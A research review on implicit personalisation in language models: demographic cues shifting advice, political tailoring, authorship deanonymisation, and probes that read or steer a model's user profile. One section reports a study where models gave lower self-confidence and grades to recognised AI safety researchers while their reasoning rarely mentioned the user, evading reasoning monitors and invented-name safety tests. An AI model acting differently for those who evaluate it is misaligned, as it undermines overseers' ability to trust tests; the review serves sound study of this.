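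Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether unstated cues change film recommendations. Five open models recommended films after pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or teenage slang and one without. The study used 50 pairs for each of nine groups. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed all five models' recommendations. Cues associated with white users did not change any model's recommendations, perhaps because the defaults already resembled those the models would give white users.

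The more a model's activations differed between the two conversations, the more its recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the difference while the model wrote its answer could suppress the change. Removing the difference often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. When a conversation contained cues about two traits, such as race and age, the recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes seen with each trait's cues alone.

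However, the signal that Yan and colleagues removed may represent the subject of the conversation as well as the user's identity. When a user mentions Kwanzaa, films about Black families are related to that subject whoever is asking. A test could have the user say that they are a white teacher preparing a lesson on Kwanzaa. If the recommendations stayed the same, the subject would be the better explanation.

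### Advice after real conversations

Template conversations are easy to control but don't sound much like real ones. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) instead used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between people and chatbots that also records the participants' age, gender, ethnicity and other details. The researchers had Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answer questions about medical care, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries, with each conversation placed before the questions. They designed the questions so that the right answer wouldn't depend on who was asking.

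The study measures *sensitivity* as the share of questions on which a group's answers differed significantly from those of a reference group, such as white or male users. It measures *bias* as the tendency of those differences to go in the same direction across all the questions in an area. Sensitivity was high, exceeding 50% in some areas for Black users compared with white users and for women compared with men. Bias was much smaller. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white users and Llama recommended higher ones to women, but the largest average gap was just over $400. Older users were less likely than younger ones to be told to see a doctor for the same symptoms.

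A model can show high sensitivity even if fewer than half of its answers changed, because with thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues also measured the probability of each answer, which can shift without changing the one a user would see. They chose the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

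*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this work and recorded the models' actual answers. It used PRISM and a second collection of 26,521 conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. Where groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. On the yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points. But the salaries recommended in two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

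The topic of the earlier conversation best predicted these individual differences. Users who had discussed luxury travel tended to get higher salary recommendations than those who had discussed budgets or job-hunting. The table shows the average gap between the salaries Gemma recommended for two users.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

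A change of topic added about $180 to the gap, while a change of group added at most $14. Most of the variation remained even between users with the same topic and group, so broad topic labels leave much of it unexplained.

The models were also poor at recognising the groups. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess seven traits from each PRISM conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. So the differences that Kearney and colleagues found probably don't come mainly from models recognising who is asking. Some of the influences make no obvious sense, such as models recommending a doctor more often to people who had discussed pets.

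A model can disadvantage a group without identifying it. Younger people in PRISM talked more about job-hunting, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Someone who asks for too little money because of such a recommendation is worse off whether the model reacted to their age or to their topic.

### Different cues, different conclusions

Researchers who test for racial or gender bias often use a single cue, such as a first name, and treat the result as the model's response to the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single cue is enough to support that conclusion. Using 14.8 million prompts, they asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, African American English, an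 earlier conversation or an explicit statement. They also asked the models to infer the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | Below 2% | Below 2% |

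The kind of cue affected the advice more than the race it was meant to signal. The same kind of cue changed the advice in almost the same way for Black and white users (a correlation of about 0.98), while different kinds of cue for the same race had less similar effects (about 0.66). In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave opposite results for which race got more favourable advice. A test using only one cue would have found a racial gap in the opposite direction from the majority of cues 32% of the time.

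The third model, OLMo 2 7B, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its advice than in the other two models' advice. This is good evidence that wording can change a model's advice without the model making any guess it can report. The prompt's reading difficulty predicted the advice in all nine combinations.

A model's guess about the user's race also mattered in seven of the nine. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed that the user was white, after the analysis accounted for the race the prompt was meant to suggest and the prompt's reading difficulty. Its guess had no significant effect on medical or legal advice. Kearney and colleagues found a salary gap in the opposite direction for non-white users of other models, so neither result supports a general claim about how chatbots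 treat Black users who ask about pay.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found that different cues for the same group lead to different disparities, and that highly explicit cues have stronger effects. Tests that state the user's race may therefore exaggerate the disparities that arise when people write normally. A better test would use several cues that real users produce, report results for each separately, and check what the model infers from each cue and how the cue changes the prompt's reading difficulty.

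### Weak writing in, weak writing out

Zhou and colleagues found that people who write less fluently can also get worse answers. They built a dataset, FABLE, to find out which features of non-native English matter. A model translated real writing requests from Chinese into English, with content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling each set to a level from 1 to 4. This produced 190,911 versions, and 34 open-weight models answered the same sample of 5,000.

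The models mostly didn't copy spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers. But prompts with weaker vocabulary, poorer organisation or less developed content got answers with similar weaknesses. For each one-point improvement in a feature of the prompt, the overall quality of the answer rose by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale. Moving a single feature from the lowest level to the highest would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42, compared with about 0.21 from using a model ten times larger.

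Part of this gap may reflect missing information. Prompts at the lowest level of content contain vague ideas, and any writer would struggle to produce a good essay or email from them. When Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with closely matched meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still predicted better answers, but organisation made almost no difference and better grammar predicted slightly worse answers. Another language model judged the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.55, so the ranking of these features is less certain than the overall trend.

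The study didn't measure what the models inferred about the writers. The models may have assumed the user would prefer simpler text, or they may just have continued in the style of the prompt. Either way, the result is unhelpful for someone who wants a polished letter because their own English is limited. That user can probably get a better letter by naming its reader, such as by asking for "a formal letter to a landlord in fluent English", which gives the model a style to aim for other than the user's own.

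### Guessing a user's politics

ChatGPT can carry information about a user from one chat to the next through custom instructions, which users write themselves, and a memory feature, which saves details from earlier chats. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used both to give ChatGPT-4o a user's opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. The four opinions were typical of either a Republican or a Democratic voter in the US, but never mentioned a party. The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects.

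ChatGPT's suggestions for improving America included finishing barriers at the border when its custom instructions contained the Republican opinions, and clean energy and automatic voter registration when they contained the Democratic ones. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT with the Republican opinions recommended church programmes and secure borders. None of the four opinions concerned immigration or religion, so ChatGPT seems to have inferred a wider political outlook from them.

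The overlap in wording is much less clear. The researchers measured the number of distinct words two answers shared as a fraction of all the distinct words in either. Answers for opposing politics averaged 0.24 or 0.25, whichever feature carried the opinions. The two Democratic versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, were more alike, at 0.30, but the two Republican versions averaged only 0.23. The Democratic answers were also about as close to the answers ChatGPT gave without any opinions (0.31 and 0.32), so their similarity may reflect its default answers more than any tailoring. Most questions got only one answer per condition, so the tests need repeating to show how typical the suggestions about borders and churches are.

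The MIT LIDS article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that earlier conversations made models more likely to mirror a user's political beliefs only when the models could accurately infer those beliefs. We would expect this pattern if the user profile causes the mirroring, since a model can't tailor its answer to a view it hasn't identified.

### What frontier models infer and what they use

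Most of these experiments used small or older models. In August 2026, informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 compared what the models inferred about users with the advice they gave. The models could clearly draw on stereotypes. When asked to invent a character from a first name, they gave José an income of about $42,000 a year and Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for both.

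The most informative test involved two users who never stated their social class. Over several messages, one mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Both then asked the same question about what salary to request. The tester asked the model what each user probably earned only afterwards. These are Gemini's figures.

| User | Estimated income | Recommended salary |
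|---|---|---|
| Aspen and boarding school | $800,000 to $1 million | About $147,500 |
| Double shifts and heating trouble | About $85,000 | About $145,000 |

The advice differed by less than 2% even though the estimated incomes differed roughly tenfold. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but cited Aspen and boarding school as clues.

Recommendations, by contrast, changed with the user's writing style. A user who wrote "hii 😊 looking for a book rec!!" got more romance and romantic comedy, while one who asked bluntly got more science fiction and thrillers. When asked afterwards, the models consistently described the first user as probably a woman. Travel suggestions included more about safety and wellness for users whose style seemed feminine, and more about adventure, surfing and nightlife for those whose style seemed masculine, even when the destinations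 were similar.

The tester tentatively suggests that post-training left the stereotypes in place but taught models when to use them. A model would then use an inferred trait when that looks like catering to someone's taste, but not when it looks like discrimination. Small open models seem to lack this restraint. When the tester steered three of them towards a higher estimate of the user's social class, their salary recommendations rose by 141%. Steering can affect a model much more strongly than any message would, though, so this figure isn't comparable with Gemini's 2%.

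A simpler explanation is that models use a trait when it is relevant. The right salary to request depends mostly on the job and the applicant's experience, and a childhood at boarding school is weak evidence of either. A book recommendation depends on the user's taste, and the model has almost no other information about it. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester needs questions where a trait is relevant but using it might look discriminatory. For example, age affects the risk from some medical symptoms. A model that used only relevant traits would adjust its advice for a user who seemed elderly, while one that avoided any appearance of discrimination would not.

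The order of the questions also makes it unclear whether Gemini withheld its estimates of the users' incomes. It gave them only after its salary advice, so it may not have formed them until the tester asked. With an open model, a researcher could use a probe to check whether the estimate was already represented internally when the model wrote its advice.

The samples were too small to rule out modest biases. In 40 answers about chest symptoms, signed with at least six different names, no user was told that the symptoms were probably nothing. But that is only about seven answers per name. If a model dismissed one group's symptoms 35% of the time, a set of seven answers would still contain no dismissals about one time in twenty. Chest symptoms are also a poor test, because almost any careful adviser would recommend seeing a doctor. Kearney and colleagues chose questions on which models are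 uncertain, which gives a bias more chance to show. The pay tests could easily have missed an effect the size of GPT-5.2's $1,239.

An emoji might lead a model to recommend lighter books because it makes the message more cheerful, whatever gender the model infers. *What gives you away*, an informal study of small open models, offers a way to separate the effect of tone from the effect of inferred gender. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding one emoji to a message moved a probe's estimate of the user's gender about 18 times as far as a random edit did, and always towards female when it changed the prediction. In one example, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence, and adding an emoji made the advice more reassuring and more focused on anxiety. That change disappeared when the experimenter kept the emoji but steered the gender estimate back to male.

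This is the right kind of experiment, but it is a single example from a very small model. Outsiders can't steer GPT-5.6 or Gemini, so they would have to vary tone and gender separately. They could ask for a book in either a cheerful or a blunt tone, and mention either "my book club for dads" or "my book club for mums". If the models recommended romance as often to cheerful dads as to cheerful mums, tone would explain the result. If they recommended it more often to blunt mums than to blunt dads, they would be using gender.

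The best-supported part of the tester's account is that a model can draw a strong conclusion about someone and still give nearly the same advice. A strong inference about someone is therefore not evidence of a large bias in the advice. It is much less certain whether models distinguish taste from discrimination.

### When adapting helps and when it is bias

Jin and colleagues propose three questions for judging implicit personalisation, each based on a tradition in moral philosophy. Does the adapted answer do more good than the ordinary one? Does using the inferred trait break a law or rule, such as a ban on discrimination? Would people accept the practice if they knew about it? A model easily passes all three if it assumes that someone who writes "colour" means a soccer ball by "football". Writing worse essays for speakers of a dialect fails at least the first and third, and possibly the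 second. Telling people what they already believe is harder to judge by their satisfaction alone, because it may please them while leaving them misinformed.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the trait affects the right answer. Tonneau and colleagues gave the job, location, education and experience in their salary questions, so any difference by race was bias, even when it favoured Black users. A difference caused by an earlier chat about luxury travel is also an error, although it may not single out any group. But a user's country often determines which law applies, so ignoring good evidence about it would make the answer worse.

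A guess about the user should be well supported as well as relevant before a model acts on it. If the spelling "colour" leads a model to describe the wrong ball, the user will notice at once, but an Australian given British tax rules because of the same spelling may file the wrong form. The more harm a mistake would do, and the harder it would be to spot, the stronger the evidence a model should need before it narrows an answer to one kind of user.

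Travel advice falls in between. Many women would want to know about safety, but so would many men, and a woman who hoped to go surfing loses out if the model suggests a spa instead. The model could avoid relying on the stereotype by giving everyone the safety information and asking what they enjoy. A single book suggestion matters less, but a reader who is only ever shown romance can't tell what the model left out.

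There is little direct evidence about how people experience this over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied the longer-term effects of personalised models, but it covered only traits that participants had stated, and its system prompts told the model not to speculate about other traits. So its findings can't show whether people benefit when a model guesses their traits, or whether they would object if they found out.

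## Testing whether the model treats people it recognises differently

AI agents often have the user's e-mail address, which can reveal exactly who the user is, whereas a spelling or a job title only suggests what kind of person they are. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run programs, includes the user's account e-mail address in the text the model reads. OpenClaw, another agent program, asks for the user's name during set-up, and an agent may also find a name in the files it opens. If that person appears often in the training text, the user profile could include their job, publications and opinions.

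*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, tested whether models treat people they recognise differently. It uses the term *user awareness* for a model's ability to infer who it is talking to and use that inference.

### Separating fame, employer and field

The researchers prepared 280 identities in four groups of 70. The table gives one example from each.

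| Group | Example | Background supplied |
|---|---|---|
| General population | Kyle Joffrion | Student |
| Unknown people in AI | Kyle Joffrion | MIRI, an AI safety organisation |
| Well-known people in AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI |
| Well-known people outside AI | Christian Klien | Racing driver |

Kyle Joffrion is an invented person. Comparing Joffrion the student with Joffrion the MIRI employee shows the effect of the employer, because the name stays the same. Employer and field are harder to separate, since an address at MIRI also reveals that the user works on AI. Comparing Joffrion at MIRI with Yudkowsky isolates the effect of the name. The actors, musicians and athletes in the last group show whether fame matters without any connection to AI.

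Each identity appeared in Claude Code in three places: the account's e-mail address, the name of the working folder, and a memory file with the user's name and background. To check that Claude could connect these details to a real person, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about the user. It recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people, though it sometimes added that the user might just be someone with the same name.

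### How Claude's answers shifted

The four tasks had nothing to do with the user's identity. In the first, Claude chose what it would do in a dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would actually do it. In one dilemma, an agent was handing out food vouchers when a starving person who wasn't on the list asked for one. In the second task, Claude estimated its chance of solving a very hard academic question without attempting it. In the third, it graded an assistant's answer from 1 to 10, and in the fourth, it responded to requests that could be harmful or innocent.

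Every identity got the same 100 or so items in each task. A person's *shift* is their average result minus the average for the general population, so zero means Claude treated them like an ordinary user.

With well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the hard problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower. When asked whether it would follow through, it reasoned before answering 4 percentage points more often. These average differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Claude refused these people's borderline requests about as often as anyone else's on average, though how guarded its answers were varied from person to person.

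Unknown people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction. Celebrities outside AI hardly changed Claude's confidence in its own actions, so fame alone doesn't explain the result. The employer explains part of the shift, and recognising the name adds to it.

### A few people account for the largest shifts

Zhong and colleagues ranked all 280 identities by the average size of their shifts, ignoring direction. The 23 well-known AI safety researchers among them took the top five places and eight of the top ten. Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the largest shifts. With Askell as the user, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5.0 points. That is nearly eight standard deviations from the general-population average, far more than expected for the largest of 280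 random results. These shifts describe how the models behave and are not evidence about the people named.

The researchers then tested Askell's name on 24 models from six families, using a plain system prompt in place of Claude Code. They compared it with the names of two invented Anthropic employees and two invented people with ordinary Gmail addresses. With Askell's name, 22 of the 24 models were less confident about their own actions than with the Gmail users' names, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Grades fell in 21 models when the researchers presented the answer one way (significantly in 13) and in 22 when they presented it another way (significantly in 12). No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction. Newer models didn't consistently show larger or smaller shifts.

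Testing every model with the same person may understate the effect in some of them. When the researchers ran the full list on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, safety-related identities again took eight of the top ten places, but Yudkowsky came first and Askell 45th. An invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came second, so on some models an employer can matter as much as a famous name.

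### A recognised name compared with a stated job

A simpler explanation is that Claude responds only to the fact that the user studies AI behaviour. To test this, Zhong and colleagues took 32 invented employees of leading AI labs and described each in three ways, changing one sentence about their work. The person either maintained the systems that serve the model, built tests of its abilities, or tested deployed assistants for misaligned behaviour.

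The last description lowered Claude's confidence by 3.82 points on average, more than twice the average shift for well-known AI figures, but it seems to work differently. With some of these invented people, Claude raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 48% of responses and referred to who the user was in 25%. With reasoning turned off, the shift fell to 1.70 points, or 45% of its original size. The shift for well-known AI figures kept 80% to 83% of its size, and the shift for Askell barely changed.

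The effect of a stated job therefore depends more on explicit reasoning, perhaps because a sentence about testing Claude gives it an obvious reason to wonder whether it is being tested. A recognised name can influence the answer without that reasoning. The two causes may still overlap, since the stated job had the larger effect even with reasoning off.

### How seldom the reasoning mentions the user

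Developers sometimes monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour, but this would have revealed little in the main run. Another model checked 14,066 trials and found that the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 118 of them, or 0.84%. The researchers had chosen trials from the identities with the most extreme results, so mentions were rare even where the effects were strongest. For Claude, they could see only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

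In the tests with Askell's name, older models mentioned the user much more often than most recent ones. The rate was 64% for GLM-4.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, but below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models in the study. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception among recent models, at 63%. The shifts in confidence and grading persisted even where mentions were rare. To detect these shifts, a developer has to compare answers given to different users, because reading the reasoning for one user at a time would miss most of them.

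### What this means for tests with invented names

Safety tests often use made-up people and companies. Zhong and colleagues warn that such tests can miss behaviour that appears only with real, important users. A model could pass every test with an invented user such as Kyle Joffrion and still act differently for a head of state or the chief executive of its developer. The study found nothing this serious.

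A safety researcher who tests Claude through a personal account may get answers that ordinary users wouldn't. If Claude sounds modest about its abilities in those tests, that may be partly because it recognises the researcher's name.

A team can check for both problems by running the same questions with no identity, with several invented people, with invented people at a real employer, and with a colleague who has agreed to take part. Using more questions makes it easier to tell a real difference from chance. By the study's estimate, one person's average confidence over 100 dilemmas has a standard deviation of 0.45 points from chance alone, so the standard deviation of the difference between two people is about 0.45 × √2 = 0.64 points. A shift of 1.4 points is only 2.2 times that, but with 400 dilemmas it would be 4.4 times. Results also differ slightly between ordinary users, so the comparison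 needs several of them.

Telling Claude to be objective, or attributing the answer to a different model, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Some detailed scoring guides closed it, including three of the four that other models wrote, but the longest guide didn't. Teams that use a model to grade answers can try these methods, but keeping the user's identity out of the grader's prompt is simpler.

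### How much weight the results can bear

The average effects are small. If Claude gave an ordinary user a confidence of 80%, a shift of 1.4 points would make it 78.6%, which few people would notice. Most of the shift is also shared across all the results. The names of well-known AI figures changed the relative position of only 13 of the 100 dilemmas and 28 of the 100 quoted answers that Claude graded. Someone using the grades to choose the better of two answers would therefore usually make the same choice under either name, but an answer near a fixed pass mark might pass under one name and fail under the other.

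The choice of people, tasks and models probably makes the effects look larger than they typically are. The researchers chose the AI figures by hand and favoured safety researchers, so the group's average doesn't describe AI researchers in general. After a pilot, they expanded only the tasks that had shown an effect, using Claude models that had shown some of the largest effects. Several tasks with clearer right answers, such as judging whether a transcript showed a model cheating, had shown no effect.

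The study also measured what Claude said about itself without checking whether those statements were accurate. Models' estimates of their own knowledge are often inaccurate, so lower confidence could be an improvement. If Claude is normally overconfident, the safety researchers may be getting more accurate answers, though that would still be a problem for everyone else.

Nobody knows the cause, but Zhong and colleagues think the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training, since companies have little reason to train models to respond differently to particular researchers. One possibility is that text by and about these researchers contains a lot of doubt about what models say about themselves, and a model that adapts its answer to the user might express more doubt too. This would explain why athletes have little effect and why an invented employee of a safety organisation can have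 a large one. It doesn't explain why Askell ranks first on Claude and 45th on GLM-5.2. Researchers could test the idea by training an open model on articles about two invented people, only one of whom doubts models' self-reports, and presenting each as the user.

### Recognising a writer from prose alone

Removing the e-mail address may not make a user anonymous. *Truesight* is an informal name for a model's ability to infer things about an author from a text, sometimes including their identity. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It also named her on a friend's computer and through the API, so leaked account details are an unlikely explanation. It failed to identify friends who had published little, although for one of them it guessed two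 people from her circle. *Claude knows who you are* (2026) reports the same result as Piper's for a writer who describes having only a very minor presence online.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web search, list of candidates or other samples. This is harder than the task in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), where a system searches candidate profiles to match accounts to people. Their largest private set was 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5.5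 and 22% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Fable 5.2 identified writers more often when it was already familiar with them. The researchers gave it only each reviewer's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. It identified the writer of 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with no recent activity there.

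Models can use citations and topic, as well as style, to identify writers. In public reviews from scientific journals, Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. For 34 recent papers on language technology, Opus 5.5 named an author 12% of the time when given five keywords and asked to suggest researchers in the area. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when it was given the full text and asked to name the author.

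Paraphrasing a text shows how much its style helps a model identify the author. When another model paraphrased a smaller set of private reviews to disguise the author, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. For papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because it can still recognise the authors from the research itself.

A model that doesn't name the author may still have recognised them. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* points out that asking a model can show that it knows something, but can't show that it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.8 refused requests to name an author more often than Opus 4.7, and according to *Claude doesn't know who you are*, it never identified a writer whom Opus 4.7 had named. Commenters disagreed about whether training had removed the ability or only discouraged the model from using it. The results for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 show that later Claude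 models have the ability. Whether a model answers can also depend on how it is accessed. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the programming interface.

The reasons a model gives for identifying someone also may not show how it did so. Piper found many of them absurd, including a claim that effective altruists famously love a film mentioned in one of her drafts. Account settings can mislead too. One reader who repeated the experiment kept getting names from a list of favourite writers in their own preferences, and Claude named Piper only after they deleted the list. Desai and colleagues ran most of their tests through the API because Claude Code had quoted the account owner's e-mail address while identifying a text the owner had written.

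All these tests required the model to name the author. They don't show that a model identifies the author unprompted while answering an ordinary question, or that its answer changes as a result. Zhong and colleagues supplied the identity directly, so their study doesn't show this either. A researcher could combine the two methods by having well-known safety researchers write the dilemmas in their own words, with no names or account details. The researcher would then compare Claude's confidence on the originals and on paraphrases. Repeating this with little-known researchers in the same field would show how much paraphrasing alone changes the answers. Until someone does this, a prolific writer who wants to get the answers ordinary users get should have someone else write the questions.

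## Reading and changing the user profile inside the model

In 2024 an informal experiment tested how much GPT-3.5 could infer about people from their writing. The researchers gave it essays from old dating profiles, averaging about 300 words, and asked about each essay's writer. They left out essays with words that gave away the writer's gender. GPT-3.5 got gender right 86% of the time, ethnicity 82% and education 79%. A baseline based only on how common each answer was would have scored 50%, 60% and 56%. On sexual orientation, GPT-3.5 scored 67%, well below the baseline's 93%.

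A model can infer traits from text when asked to. To find out whether a chat model also does this while answering an ordinary question, and whether the inferences affect its answer, researchers have to look at its activations. They have used linear probes, decoders that answer questions about activations in plain language, and a method that jointly learns to read and change the user profile. All of these require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use them only on open-weight models.

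### Linear probes for four traits

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked inside LLaMa2Chat-13B for representations of four user traits: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Probes need labeled examples, and the researchers found no suitable collection of real chats, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations, each with a user who had a given trait. GPT-4 then guessed the traits from the conversations. Its guesses matched the intended labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it couldn't judge education reliably.

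For each trait, the researchers trained two kinds of probe. For a *reading probe*, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and took the activations x at its final token. The probe estimates the probability of one value of the trait, such as "adolescent", as

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩)

Here ⟨x, θ⟩ is the sum of the activations weighted by θ, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. For a *control probe*, they left out the extra sentence and used the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model replies.

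To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten layers while the model wrote its answer. They tested this with 30 questions per trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered once towards each of two opposite values of the trait. GPT-4 then tried to match the answers to the values, with a 50% chance of success by guessing.

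| Trait | Reading probe, accuracy | Control probe, accuracy | Reading probe, steering success | Control probe, steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The reading probes predicted the labels slightly better, but the control probes changed the answers more reliably. The direction that best predicts a trait is therefore not always the best for changing behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because they were trained on activations from many different requests, while the reading probes were trained on a single task, describing the user.

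Steering could change the factual content of the model's answers as well as their style. When a user asked how to get from Boston to Hawaii, the model at first suggested direct and connecting flights. When steered towards treating the user as having low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights, although a user's income doesn't affect which flights exist.

### Why high accuracy isn't enough

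A probe can score well without finding a user profile, because the user's traits may be identifiable from the conversation alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this with the conversations from the dashboard study. A classifier given only the user's words, not the model's activations, identified the traits with 91% to 98% accuracy. Every control probe scored lower than this kind of classifier.

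This is partly because models write stereotyped users. When the text classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the conversations. The paper concludes that the published accuracies don't establish whether LLaMa2Chat has a user profile. A better test would use conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the user's trait.

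*From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024) describes another check, which tested whether the dashboard study's probe for socioeconomic status responded to the user or just to words associated with wealth. Viégas and Wattenberg, who supervised that study, compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car". Both sentences mention an expensive car, but only the first is good evidence that the user is rich. They repeated the comparison with other brands, from Kia upwards, and concluded that the probe does track the user. The check is easy to adapt to other traits. For example, a probe for medical expertise should distinguish "I'm a cardiologist" from "My neighbour is a cardiologist".

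Steering is stronger evidence than accuracy, but it can change a model's answers without changing its estimate of who is asking. Pushing the activations towards "female" might only make words about dresses more probable. A useful control is to ask about someone else, such as what the user's brother should wear. If steering the user's gender changes that answer just as much, the direction probably represents gender as a topic rather than the user's gender.

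### Showing users their own profile

Chen and colleagues built the probes into a chat interface called TalkTuner. A panel beside the chat showed the model's current estimate of each trait, with a confidence level. Users could fix an estimate at 0% or 100% and have the model rewrite its answer.

Nineteen people used the system to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. However, all the participants had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. If the two oldest were under 65, labeling everyone as an adult woman with a degree would have been right 86% of the time. The 78% figure is therefore poor evidence of how well the probes distinguish one real user from another. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

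The controls were more informative, because they let people see how the model answered the same request for someone else. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the model shortened the trip to eight days when he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Another, a woman who also got better answers with the male setting, said it made her sad that the settings that produced them "didn't actually match my profile".

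Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the model's guesses about them in the panel, and seven worried about privacy. But one pointed out that the model would still have a profile of the user if the profile were hidden. On average, participants strongly wanted to see the profile (6.1 on a seven-point scale) and to be able to change it (6.0).

### What the model infers and what is true

One man in the study never mentioned his gender. The panel showed him as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses. The model had apparently inferred that he was a woman, and the probe correctly detected that mistaken inference.

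What a probe's output should be compared with therefore depends on the question. The comparison should be with the truth if the question is whether a company could learn someone's gender from their chats, but with what the model inferred if the question is why it gave a certain answer. Chen and colleagues trained their probes using the traits that the writing model had been told to portray as labels. A probe trained this way may learn to correct the chat model's mistakes, and so miss the inferences that lead to bad answers.

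Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from Transluce, avoid this problem by using the model's revealed beliefs as labels. They measure a revealed belief in four steps:

1. Take a conversation x and a trait, such as the user's country.
2. Add a question whose answer depends on the trait, such as "Where can I renew my driver's license?"
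3. Sample several answers from the model.
4. Have another model judge which value each answer assumes, with "none of the above" as an option, and average the judgments.

If the answers direct the user to an office in Tokyo, the revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan. Using several questions makes the result more reliable, because a single question may favour one answer no matter who is asking.

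The method also has to distinguish between what the model inferred about a particular user and what it assumes about everyone. The researchers found that the model tends to assume the user is in the USA. Suppose it does so in 85% of its answers to the licence question when the system prompt is empty. If the figure is still 85% when the system prompt mentions Chicago, there is no sign that the model used the clue. If a prompt that mentions Tokyo raises the figure for Japan from 1% to 90%, the model clearly used the clue.

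Choi and colleagues therefore asked each question with an empty system prompt as well. They kept an example only if the intended value was the most probable one and

p(a) > p_baseline(a) + 0.01

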